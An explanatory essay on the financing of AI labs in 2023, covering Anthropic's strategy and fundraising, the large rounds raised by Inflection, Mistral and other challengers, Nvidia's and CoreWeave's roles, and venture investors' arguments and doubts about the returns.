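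Anthropic had some early signs that models could help build their successors. It wrote in the same essay that "we already see the beginnings of this process", and gave as examples constitutional AI and the code-writing models that made its researchers more productive. It gave no measurement of the time they saved. This argument was a small part of the public case in 2023 but has since become a large one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. It reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

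Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. If two labs improve in exactly the same way, each at a speed that depends on how good its own models are, and one started six months earlier, the follower reaches every level six months after the leader, however strong the feedback is. The difference between them on a given day can still grow. If capability by some measure doubles every year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every three months, the factor is 4. For the follower never to catch up, the leader must use that difference to take away what the follower needs, such as customers, chips, staff or investors.

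Rising training costs were the most likely way for the leaders to get out of reach. At the growth rate that Epoch AI later measured, 2.4 times a year, a training run that cost $78 million in 2023 would cost $1.1 billion in 2026. Few investors could pay that, and fewer would pay it to back the third- or fourth-place lab. But Anthropic itself had started from nothing in 2021 and had a competitive model within about a year, which was evidence against its argument. Anthropic would presumably have replied that this was possible only while models were cheap to train.

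The prediction was also useful for raising money, because an investor who believed it had to buy in before 2025 or not at all, and could not check it until then. If investors believed it, it might become partly true, because they would stop funding the labs behind the leaders.

### Whether Anthropic meant to lead

Critics on LessWrong were alarmed for another reason. Many had supported Anthropic believing that it would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. In March 2023 one critic reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up a race. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had discussed this with Amodei in October 2022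 and remembered a more detailed plan, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to release a better model before catching up.

All of this is second-hand, and some people at Anthropic remember it differently. Employees have said that the company never explicitly committed to refrain from advancing the state of the art, and was only describing its priorities at the time. One of them, who had looked into the strategy before joining, got the impression that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, but not that it would hold back from advancing the state of the art.

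Anthropic's published position was narrower than what Moskovitz and Branwen understood. *Core views* said that Anthropic generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating such capabilities. For example, it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some readers inferred that Claude was still slightly ahead of any public model when Anthropic wrote this. Anthropic described limits on what it published and released, but set none on what it trained.

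One defence of the deck is that it was about companies that *train* the best models. A lab could train the best model, keep it for internal use and sell a weaker one. But then it could not rely on revenue to extend its lead, because customers would go to whoever sold the best model. The lead would have to come mainly from investors' money and from models that speed up research inside the lab. That is possible, but it is an odd plan to offer investors who hope to earn their money back from sales.

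Others have argued that "anyone" meant only new entrants, but this reading is strained, since Anthropic was raising the money to compete with OpenAI. The economics behind it are sound, though. On this view, the market would settle into two or three labs at roughly the same level. If a newcomer spent $10 billion to reach third place, the incumbents would cut prices or release improvements they had held back, and the newcomer would go bankrupt. Anthropic could then be too far ahead for new companies to catch while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind. Other industries with very high fixed costs, such as computer processors, have settled into much the same pattern.

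A blunter defence is that founders exaggerate to investors and everybody knows it. Critics answered that exaggerating a plan is different from announcing the opposite of it. If Amodei had promised Moskovitz not to seek a meaningful lead, either Moskovitz or the investors had been misled. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they don't know how firm Amodei's assurances were and only extracts of the deck are public. But a donor who had heard what Moskovitz heard and a fund manager who had read the deck would have expected quite different companies.

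### Anthropic's safety case for raising money

Anthropic had set out in *Core views*, a month before the deck became public, why a company worried about AI should build it at all. It gave four reasons for working with the largest models:

- The gravest dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers cannot study them in weaker ones.
- Some safety methods, constitutional AI among them, work only on large models.
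- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

Anthropic admitted that this led to "a difficult trade-off". It had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". But if it was too cautious, the most careful researchers would only work with systems far behind the frontier.

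Anthropic needed investors, and in time customers, because it did not expect donors to cover the cost of even the best models of the day, let alone later ones. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a forum post from early 2023 based on talks with people inside and outside the company, gives this reasoning. After FTX collapsed, it was hard to dispute that donations would fall short.

Readers of that post questioned whether Anthropic needed large models. One had never seen a list of the behaviours that appear only in large models and are important enough to justify the risk, and asked for one. It was also unclear why Anthropic wanted to be a "top player", since studying large models does not in itself require competing with OpenAI. *Core views* gives good reasons for having access to large models, including their weights, but weaker reasons for owning one. To justify ownership, Anthropic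 argued that somebody has to work with large models and also put safety first, and that it did not trust the existing labs to do so.

Anthropic also hoped to change how other labs behaved. Staff argued that a leading lab has more influence on the field's norms and more credibility with governments than one that only publishes papers. Anthropic wrote that it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and that it would let an outside organisation evaluate the models. If safety methods also made models more useful to customers, competitors would have a commercial reason to copy those methods. Amodei still held this view in 2025, when Big Technology, a technology newsletter, reported that he hoped Anthropic's size would help him influence the direction of the industry.

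In published notes titled *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak called the essay "awfully unpersuasive on AI risk" because it does not discuss anybody's incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to go faster, and that a company claiming it will resist needs to explain how. Matuschak also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The point about incentives was stronger, since a month later the deck showed what Anthropic was offering its funders.

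Supporters also argued that Anthropic might draw away investors and customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. There is little sign that it did in 2023. Investors wanted more OpenAI shares than were for sale, and Microsoft's $10 billion would not have gone to Anthropic. The money Google invested in Anthropic might otherwise have paid for Google's own models, which would make the net effect on the race small, but nobody outside Google knows.

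Anthropic's answer to the concern about incentives was its governance. The forum post reported, as hearsay, that the company had taken great care to give investors very little influence over its decisions. Announcing the Series C, Anthropic thanked its investors for supporting "different approaches to corporate governance" and promised details within months. The arrangement was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and most of the strategic partners' shares carry no votes. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. These rules protect Anthropic from being outvoted by its investors, but they do not reduce its need for the next funding round. *Core views*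 had described a scenario in which safety proves unsolvable and Anthropic's job would be to "sound the alarm" and help stop the development of dangerous AI. By the deck's reasoning, Anthropic would have to do this when its investors were expecting returns.

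## March to December 2023: the funding of the challengers

In 2023 at least nine more developers of large models raised over $100 million each, though several had little revenue and some had nothing to sell. If Anthropic was right that nobody would catch the leading labs after 2025 or 2026, money invested in companies trailing those labs was mostly wasted. Many investors either disagreed or thought they had picked a future leader.

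Adept was building a model to operate ordinary software for its users, and Character.AI ran a website where people chatted with invented characters. Cohere in Canada, AI21 Labs in Israel and Aleph Alpha in Germany sold language models to businesses. Kai-Fu Lee, who had held senior posts at Google in China, founded the Chinese lab 01.AI. The other challengers were Musk's xAI, Inflection AI in California and Mistral AI in Paris.

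### Ten rounds

Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI and from the *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (Burke, 2024) by PitchBook, a company that records private deals. The figures for Adept and Character.AI come from the companies' own announcements.

| Company | Date (2023) | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Form of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | March | $350 million | At least $1 billion | General Catalyst, Spark Capital | Shares |
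| Character.AI | March | $150 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Shares |
| Cohere | June | $270 million | Over $2.1 billion | Inovia Capital | Shares |
| Mistral, seed round | June | €105 million ($113 million) | About €240 million | Lightspeed | Shares |
| Inflection | June | $1.3 billion | About $4 billion | Microsoft, Nvidia, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt | Shares, paid for in cash and cloud credits |
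| Aleph Alpha | November | $486 million | Undisclosed | Bosch Ventures, Schwarz Group, Ipai | Shares, research funding and orders |
| AI21 Labs | August to November | $208 million | $1.4 billion | Pitango, Walden Catalyst and others | Shares |
| 01.AI | November to December | $200 million | $1 billion | Alibaba | Undisclosed |
| Mistral, second round | December | $415 million | About $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Shares, reportedly with some convertible debt |
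| xAI | December | $135 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Shares |

The headline amounts of these rounds add up to $3.6 billion, little more than a third of what Microsoft had promised OpenAI in January. The rounds brought in less than $3.6 billion in new cash. PitchBook lists Aleph Alpha's full headline sum, but reportedly only a little over €100 million of it paid for shares, and most of the rest was research funding and orders from its backers. Inflection's $1.3 billion included an unknown amount of cloud credits. AI21's November total of $208 million included the $155 million it had announced in August, so adding the two would count the August sum twice. xAI was seeking up to $1 billion but had sold only $135 million of shares by early December.

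The median first round for an AI startup was about $2 million, enough for a few engineers to build a product and test demand for it. A lab has to pay for a large model before it can do that, and Mistral's first round was more than 50 times the median. Burke (2023), in *Generative AI VC Trends*, found that valuations did not depend directly on revenue, and put the rough upper limit at 100 times annual recurring revenue. Investors couldn't use that limit to price a company without revenue, so they had to judge the founders and their access to chips instead.

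### Inflection: investors who were also suppliers

Inflection released its first chatbot, Pi, less than two months before it announced its $1.3 billion funding round on 29 June. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the Google-owned lab DeepMind, ran the company and had founded it with Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Inflection AI (2023) put its total funding at $1.525 billion, so it had built Pi with at most $225 million in earlier funding. Deccan Herald cites one unnamed person for the $4 billion valuation. If that figure includes the new money, the round's investors received about a third of the company.

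Microsoft was already Inflection's cloud provider, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. Nvidia made Inflection's chips and had helped the company set speed records on an industry test. VentureBeat noted that Nvidia was the only new investor in the round.

Much of the money could therefore return to the companies that had provided it. Inflection could spend the cash as it liked, unlike the credits, but it was building its main cluster with Nvidia and CoreWeave, a young cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave could use Inflection's payments to buy more chips from Nvidia. BNN Bloomberg reported that Inflection did not disclose the split between cash and credits, so the amount that returned this way is unknown.

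The planned cluster would have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then its best for training. Inflection thought it would be the largest AI cluster in the world, ahead of Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster. At about $30,000 each, a common estimate at the time, the chips alone were worth $660 million, roughly half of the round. If Inflection paid CoreWeave for the cluster over time, it did not need the full sum up front.

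eeNews Europe's *$1.3bn to build world’s largest AI supercomputer* gives the cluster's top speed as 22 exaflops, which is 22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Large training runs often reach about 40 per cent of the top speed. At that rate, the computing that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4 would take

2.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (22 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The money gave Inflection, a company with one new chatbot, enough computing power to match GPT-4's training run in a month once its cluster was complete, but not OpenAI's data, methods or customers.

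Suleyman called it "a very traditional round" with "no real restrictions", and said that no intellectual property had changed hands, according to DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023). PitchBook, however, left the deal out of its count of conventional venture investment because a promise of cloud computing had partly replaced cash. Suleyman was talking about control. The computing credits were a restriction of a kind, but Inflection did get better terms on control than OpenAI, which had given Microsoft a licence and exclusivity.

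Microsoft was now funding a competitor of OpenAI. That fits Nadella's worry about depending on a single lab, although no published document shows that the worry prompted the investment.

### Mistral: what a four-week-old company sold

Mistral raised €105 million in June, when it had no product and had hired its first employees only days earlier. Some people welcomed a European competitor to OpenAI. Others compared the round to the large sums that venture funds had given inexperienced founders of grocery-delivery companies in 2021, according to Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*. The founders had set out their offer to investors that spring in the seven-page *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, which the news site Sifted obtained.

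Mistral's founders offered investors, above all, their own expertise. Their memo argues that most of the profit in generative AI will go to whoever makes the models, since models are hard to make. It adds that only a few small teams have built such systems, and that "the few researchers of these teams are now the limiting factor". Arthur Mensch had come from DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had led work on Meta's Llama models. One investor told Smith and Lewin that the shortage of people with this experience was a key reason for backing Mistral.

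The founders also claimed to know how to train models 10 to 100 times more efficiently than public methods allowed. The memo gives no measurement to support this. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, a DeepMind study which found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. This finding made training more efficient, but DeepMind had published it, so competitors could use it too.

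Mistral's second selling point was open weights. OpenAI kept its models on its own or Microsoft's machines and let customers send them text. Mistral proposed to release some models under a permissive licence, so that anyone could download and modify them. A bank or hospital could then run a model on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company, and programmers could connect the model's inner parts to other software. Mistral also expected openness to attract researchers and unpaid outside developers. To earn money, it planned to keep its strongest and most specialised models for paying customers.

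Mistral also promised in the memo that a group of testers would look for harmful behaviour before release. It set no budget for this safety work, though it set aside 1 per cent of funding for a foundation to support open-source development. It also promised that its models "can only be used for purposes aligned with our values". A developer can enforce that while it runs the model itself, but has very little ability to do so after others have downloaded the weights. Mistral did not explain in the memo how it would do this.

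European independence was the third attraction. Mistral argued in the memo that all the major developers were American, and that European companies risked exposing personal data to foreign law by sending it to them. Its founding team included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, and the company expected its early investors to help it obtain European text for training. But American funds led both of its 2023 rounds, with the French billionaire Xavier Niel among the other investors.

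Mistral's computing plan was much smaller than Inflection's. The company intended to rent 1,536 H100s for a year from September, about 13.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $27 million to $40 million, between a quarter and just over a third of the round. By the same calculation as for Inflection's cluster, matching GPT-4's training run would have taken Mistral almost 14 months. The founders instead aimed to beat the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT by the end of 2023, then raise another 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 for models better than GPT-4.

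Mistral was seeking more money within four months. Clark and Palazzolo reported the new talks in *Mistral, a Wannabe OpenAI of Europe, Seeks $300 Million*, and the round closed in December, at least half a year earlier than planned and at about twice the planned size. (PitchBook puts it at $434 million and Stanford HAI at $415 million.) By then Mistral had released models, and developers had downloaded them more than 500,000 times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. PitchBook's analyst compared this with MosaicML, a startup whose model had passed 100,000 downloads and which the data company Databricks had agreed to buy for $1.3 billion. Downloads are free, so they are weak evidence of future sales, but they did show that the team could build what it had promised, which investors had taken on trust in June.

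### Why Nvidia invested in its customers

Nvidia backed an estimated 35 funding rounds in 2023, nearly six times as many as in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). By mid-October it had joined 12 generative AI rounds after the seed stage, tying Andreessen Horowitz for the most of any investor in PitchBook's count. Besides Inflection, its holdings included Cohere and CoreWeave.

The usual explanation for Nvidia's investments in AI labs, that the money comes back as chip sales, is weaker for 2023 than it would be in a market with chips to spare. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a lab, which spends half of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia kept roughly 70 per cent of its sales revenue after production costs that year, so it would recover $35 million as gross profit and in effect pay $65 million for a $100 million stake. This applies only if the lab would not have bought the chips otherwise.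 Even then, chips were so scarce in 2023 that Nvidia could have sold them to someone else.

A better explanation is that Nvidia wanted a wider range of customers. Its largest buyers included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all of which were designing chips to replace some of Nvidia's. If those three came to supply computing to all the labs, they could move the work to their own chips and bargain harder over Nvidia's prices. Independent labs, and independent clouds such as CoreWeave, gave Nvidia buyers without a competing chip. The stakes were also cheap for a company whose market value passed $1 trillion in June 2023, and some might return large profits. These motives are inferences from Nvidia's position in the market. Its choice of companies fits them, but would also fit a search for good investments, since almost every promising AI startup used Nvidia's chips.

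### CoreWeave borrows against its chips

CoreWeave, which had bought its first GPU in 2017, financed the clusters it rented to young labs mostly with outside money. On 3 August 2023 it announced a $2.3 billion loan from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. It put up Nvidia H100s as security, which Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* called unusual.

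The chips were only part of the security. CoreWeave said it would spend the money on hardware for contracts that customers had already signed, and on hiring, and it named Inflection as a customer. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published when it sold shares to the public in March 2025, sets out how the loan worked:

1. CoreWeave set up a subsidiary to borrow the money, buy the servers and carry out the customer contracts. It could draw the loan in parts as it needed them.
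2. The lenders took a claim on nearly all of the subsidiary's assets and on the subsidiary itself. The parent company guaranteed the debt.
3. Each quarter the subsidiary had to repay at least a fixed amount. It had to repay more if the remaining debt was too high for the income it expected from its contracts.
4. From January 2025 it also had to keep the debt in line with the purchase price of the servers minus depreciation.

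The last rule dealt with the main weakness of chips as collateral, which is that they lose value quickly. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip bought in August 2023 would be worth about 22 per cent of its original value by March 2028, when the loan fell due. A lender that waited until then to be repaid would have had little to seize.

The lenders also charged a high interest rate, 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark for overnight dollar loans, which was then about 5.3 per cent. The total was almost 15 per cent, or about $340 million a year on the full $2.3 billion. CoreWeave accepted this because the alternative was to sell more shares, and because signed contracts gave it a good idea of what the servers would earn. By May 2026 it could borrow against its equipment at 4.5 points above the benchmark, which suggests that lenders now saw such loans as much safer.

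The two kinds of security, chips and customer contracts, could lose value together. If labs ran out of investors, they might stop paying for their clusters just as other labs were cutting back, and the price of used chips would fall along with the value of the contracts. Lenders to CoreWeave were therefore relying indirectly on venture funds and large technology companies to keep financing its customers. Nvidia sold chips to CoreWeave and owned shares in both CoreWeave and Inflection.

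### How much the year came to

Stanford HAI reported $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, between eight and nine times the 2022 figure. PitchBook counted $23.2 billion by 15 October, and $27 billion by late December, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech AI Spending Outweighs VC Investments*.

The two totals differ partly because there is no agreed list of generative AI companies. Stanford's data come from Quid, a firm whose software searches news and company records for investments, while PitchBook keeps its own list of over 1,500 startups. Both also add deals they learn of later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Stanford's next edition put 2024 at $33.9 billion, 18 per cent more than 2023, which implies a revised 2023 total of about $28.7 billion, $3.5 billion above the original. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year*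 (2024) gives a lower total for generative AI of $20.4 billion, or 48 per cent of all AI funding.

Funding totals also depend on when promised money is counted. By mid-October PitchBook had counted $23.2 billion, of which it classed only $7.9 billion as conventional venture rounds. The other $15.3 billion is exactly the sum of three deals it had set aside: Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, up to $4 billion that Amazon had promised Anthropic in September, and Inflection's $1.3 billion. PitchBook must therefore have counted the promises in full, although Microsoft and Amazon were to pay over several years and partly in computing. In October Google similarly agreed to invest $500 million in Anthropic at once and up to $1.5 billion later.

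With that deal included, the four largest come to

$10 billion + $4 billion + $2 billion + $1.3 billion = $17.3 billion.

This is 69 per cent of Stanford's original total, 64 per cent of PitchBook's and 60 per cent of Stanford's revised one. OpenAI and Anthropic account for $16 billion of it. The shares are approximate because Stanford does not say whether Quid counted promised money in full, but a few companies have most of the money under any reasonable count.

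Large companies also provided most of the money. Corporate investors took part in only 27 per cent of generative AI deals up to mid-October, but those deals made up 90 per cent of the value. Burke found that, without the three deals PitchBook set aside, investment was only on course to match 2021. Venture funds had grown more cautious as interest rates rose, and the record total depended on a few technology companies that had cash to invest and chips and cloud services to sell.

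## Mid-2023: the case investors made and the doubts about it

Venture funds supplied a small part of the money in 2023 but made much of the public case for investing. The most prolific was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian fund. Its partners argued that more computing power makes better models, that generative AI would be a new platform for the whole economy, and that building it faster was good for everyone. The usual economics of venture capital, in which one great success pays for many losses, lay behind these arguments.

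a16z was an interested party. It had reportedly bought OpenAI shares in 2022, led Character.AI's funding round in March 2023, and went on to lead Mistral's second round in December. Sequoia Capital, whose partner David Cahn published the best-known doubts, had reportedly bought OpenAI shares in 2022 too.

### More computing, better models

a16z argued in a spring 2023 guide to the cost of AI computing that generative AI has a "unique property", which is that "adding more compute directly results in a better product". Research spending in other industries usually brings diminishing returns. The fund had seen many AI companies spend more than 80 per cent of the capital they had raised on computing, and it thought access to the cheapest computing now decided which companies succeeded.

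The guide gives a rule for how much computing a model needs. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text, so for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens,

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

a16z priced this at $560,000 on Nvidia's A100 chips, if they ran at full speed throughout, and quoted other estimates of up to $4.6 million. An investor could therefore work out roughly how large a model a given sum would buy, and the scaling laws predicted how much better it would be at predicting text. Few start-ups can offer investors such good information about a product that does not exist yet.

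But the same information was available to everyone. A competitor with as much money could buy much the same improvement, so investors had reason to expect better models but not to expect any particular lab to profit from them. The argument favoured whoever could raise the most. a16z asked whether the high cost of computing would keep new companies out and said it did not know, because cheap open models had already shown how quickly the market could change.

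The fund also doubted that anyone could find ten times more human-written text than developers had already used. This doubt now looks too pessimistic. Meta trained its first Llama model, released in February 2023, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, a year later, on more than ten times as many.

### Models as a platform

Software companies built their products on Microsoft Windows and later on Amazon's cloud, and the owner of each platform earns money from all of them. Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, compared generative AI with the microchip, which made computing almost free, and the internet, which made distribution almost free. They argued that generative AI would do the same for creative work. A model could make an image in a second for a tenth of a cent, while a designer would take at least an hour and charge at least $100,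 making the model at least 100,000 times cheaper.

Casado and Wang, both of a16z, cited estimates that ChatGPT's American subscribers were already bringing in close to $500 million a year. They also praised Character.AI, whose active users spent an average of over two hours a day on its site. They did not mention in that passage that a16z had invested in the company.

The image example shows how much customers could save, not how much a lab could earn. If three labs can each make the picture for a tenth of a cent, competition will push the price towards that cost, and the customer will keep nearly all of the $100. A platform's owner avoids this only when switching to another platform is difficult. Software companies had to rewrite their Windows programs to sell them for another system, but a company that sends its text to one lab's model can switch to another's with much less work.

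a16z had published a version of this objection in January. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023), in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, divided the market into applications, models and infrastructure, and asked who would keep the profits. They estimated that application companies spent 20 to 40 per cent of their revenue on running and adapting models. If that money went to a model maker, the model maker passed about half of it on to a cloud company. Clouds therefore received at least 10 to 20 per cent of all revenue in generative AI, and more when application companies rented servers directly. They also received up to 80 or 90 per cent of what labs raised in early rounds. Cloud companies had their own strategic reasons for investing in labs, and this was one of them.

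Bornstein and colleagues argued that model makers had created the market but had not captured much of it. Their largest customers might also start building their own models once they could afford to. They found no "systemic moats" anywhere in generative AI. A moat is investors' term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's profits. The labs trained similar models on similar data with the same chips. Some labs had more money than others, and Anthropic had based its claim that the leaders would soon be out of reach on this difference. Bornstein and colleagues did not expect such advantages to last.

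Martin Casado co-wrote both essays, and the second only partly resolves the doubts raised in the first. In August he and Wang still saw nothing in the technology itself that would obviously protect a company from competitors. They argued that the savings were large enough for a company to grow quickly and build older kinds of advantage over competitors, such as a brand or a sales force. That is plausible for OpenAI, whose brand was already famous, but it was a weak reason to back a lab in fifth place.

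### "We have no moat"

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document that went further, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad stressed that the document was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were both losing to outsiders who improved free models in their spare time.

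The outsiders had started with Meta's LLaMA, whose weights someone leaked within about a week of its launch. Many adapted it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million numbers, and ordinary retraining adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains two thin matrices instead, say one of 10,000 by 4 and one of 4 by 10,000. Their product is a full-size correction, which the developer adds to the original matrix. The two thin matrices together contain 80,000 numbers, 1/1,250 as many as the original.

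This made it possible to adapt a model in an evening on a good laptop, and people could build on one another's improvements. Researchers at Berkeley trained a chatbot called Koala for $100, by Sernau's account, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also argued that large models were a handicap because a company could not retrain them quickly, and that Google's restrictions on how people used its models achieved little because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could download another.

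The weak point is the $100, which covered only the last step of training. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and Vicuna, another of Sernau's examples, was trained on conversations people had with ChatGPT. The cheap models depended on expensive ones, and somebody would have to pay for the next expensive model before the volunteers could improve on it. Koala's result is also less impressive than it sounds because it counts ties in Koala's favour.

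Customers did keep paying. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo* in the newsletter StrictlyVC. But Sernau was right that a technical lead would be hard to keep. *AI’s winner-take-all era is over*, a later essay by the venture firm Foundation Capital, says that a leading model "will look ordinary within a year". It adds that competitors can copy some abilities by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, and concludes that the model was never a lasting advantage over competitors.

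Both things can be true if customers pay for the newest model and move on when a better one appears. In the podcast discussion *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024), Bornstein described growth at most model providers as a kind of sawtooth. Such a lab earns most from a model in the months before others match it, so each month it delays releasing a finished model costs it a lot of revenue.

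Greylock's *The New Moats* drew a different lesson from the memo. Greylock, a venture firm where Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman was a partner, thought the main question was which companies would keep the profits. It expected start-ups that built products on other companies' models to do well. But established companies were moving quickly too. a16z's *Cloud Lessons for the AI Era* pointed out that most large software companies had added generative AI to their products within months of ChatGPT's launch, whereas cloud software had taken about five years to get going.

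### One winner pays for the losses

Venture funds can tolerate such doubts more easily than most investors because they expect most of their companies to disappoint. A fund can lose only the money it put into a company, but the best investments may return a hundred times that amount. StrictlyVC cites a report that the stock-market listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could create more value than all American venture-backed exits (sales and listings that let a fund cash in) since 2000 combined. If so, a fund's record over a quarter of a century could depend on whether it had invested in one of those three companies.

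Take the $4.1 billion valuation that Anthropic sought in early 2023. Suppose a fund gave the company a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $100 billion and assumed it would otherwise be worth nothing. Later funding rounds would halve the fund's percentage holding. The expected return is

0.10 × ($100 billion ÷ $4.1 billion) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 times the money.

That is a poor investment. It returns 2 per cent a year over ten years, about half what US government bonds paid in 2023, and carries a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. But the result changes quickly with the odds. The table also shows a fund that waits until the company is worth $20 billion, so its stake is diluted by 25 per cent instead of 50.

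| Chance of a $100 billion outcome | Bought at $4.1 billion, 50% dilution | Bought at $20 billion, 25% dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 times the money | 0.2 times |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
| 25% | 3.0 times | 0.9 times |
| 50% | 6.1 times | 1.9 times |

A fund that put the chance at 25 per cent expected to triple its money, and one that put it at 5 per cent expected to lose about 40 per cent. Nobody in 2023 had a reliable way to tell which estimate was right, so the result mostly reflected the investor's enthusiasm. The calculation also favoured buying early. The late fund would need odds of about 33 per cent to match the early fund's expected return of 1.2 times its money, so waiting made sense only if the fund expected to learn a great deal in the meantime.

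Funds could reduce the risk by backing competitors. If ten labs each had a 10 per cent chance and exactly one was sure to win, a fund with equal stakes in all ten would be certain of its 1.2 times return. a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* describes venture portfolios as designed to back conflicting outcomes at once. In 2023 Spark Capital led rounds in both Adept and Anthropic. Backing several labs does not protect a fund if the whole industry disappoints.

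The same arithmetic rewards a lab for being first. Suppose only the leading lab becomes worth $100 billion, while one that stays in the race but behind is worth $5 billion. A careful plan gives a lab a 10 per cent chance of leading and a 50 per cent chance of surviving behind the leader. A faster plan raises the chance of leading to 15 per cent, but the lab fails completely if it does not lead. With the same entry price and dilution as before, the fund expects

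- from the careful plan, (0.10 × $100 billion + 0.50 × $5 billion) × 0.5 ÷ $4.1 billion ≈ 1.5 times its money;
- from the faster plan, (0.15 × $100 billion) × 0.5 ÷ $4.1 billion ≈ 1.8 times.

The fund does better with the faster plan even though the chance of losing everything rises from 40 to 85 per cent. The calculation leaves out any harm that a hasty release does to other people, because shareholders can lose only what they paid. The numbers are invented to illustrate an incentive, and they are not evidence that any fund pressed a lab to act on it.

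### Cahn's $200 billion question

The most influential doubt about the spending came in September 2023 from Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*. Investors had taken Nvidia's soaring sales as proof that AI made money. Cahn pointed out that these were sales to companies building data centres, and asked how much those companies' customers would have to pay in the end. The calculation has three steps:

1. Nvidia would be selling GPUs at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023.
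2. For every dollar spent on a GPU, its owner spends about another dollar on energy to run it. That makes $100 billion.
3. The companies that use the chips need a margin, assumed to be 50 per cent, so their revenue must be twice their costs. That makes $200 billion.

Each year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime, before any profit for the cloud companies. Cahn compared this with OpenAI's reported revenue of $1 billion a year, plus deliberately generous guesses of $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple and $5 billion each for six other companies. The total is $71 billion, which leaves a gap of $129 billion, given in the essay as "$125B+".

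The comparison is flawed because the $200 billion covers the chips' whole life, while the $71 billion covers one year. If chips last five years, one year's purchases need to earn only $40 billion annually. The required annual revenue would reach $200 billion only after five years of buying at the same rate. The $71 billion was not actual revenue, but it would have been more than enough at first.

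Guido Appenzeller of a16z, who had co-written the January essay, replied that there was no gap. Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* summarises his argument that AI would become part of all software, and that $50 billion of chips was little beside the $5 trillion the world spent on information technology each year. Even $200 billion is only 4 per cent of that, so customers could afford the bill, but they also had to find the products worth buying.

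Cahn repeated the calculation the next summer in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. Critics had compared the chips to railways, which were built before there was traffic for them. Cahn replied that the owner of the only line between two cities can charge high fares, but competition sets the hourly price of computing. Chips also age much faster than track. Nvidia had promised that its next chip would perform 2.5 times as well for 25 per cent more, so a dollar would buy twice as much computing and the older chips would lose about half their value.

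Cahn expected the losses to fall mainly on investors, while start-ups would benefit from cheap computing. That suited Sequoia, which wanted to invest in start-ups that would fill the gap. The essay was also less of a warning to the labs' shareholders than many readers assumed, because a glut of chips would hurt their owners but reduce the labs' largest expense.

Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, brought the figures up to date. The table sets them beside what the labs reportedly earned.

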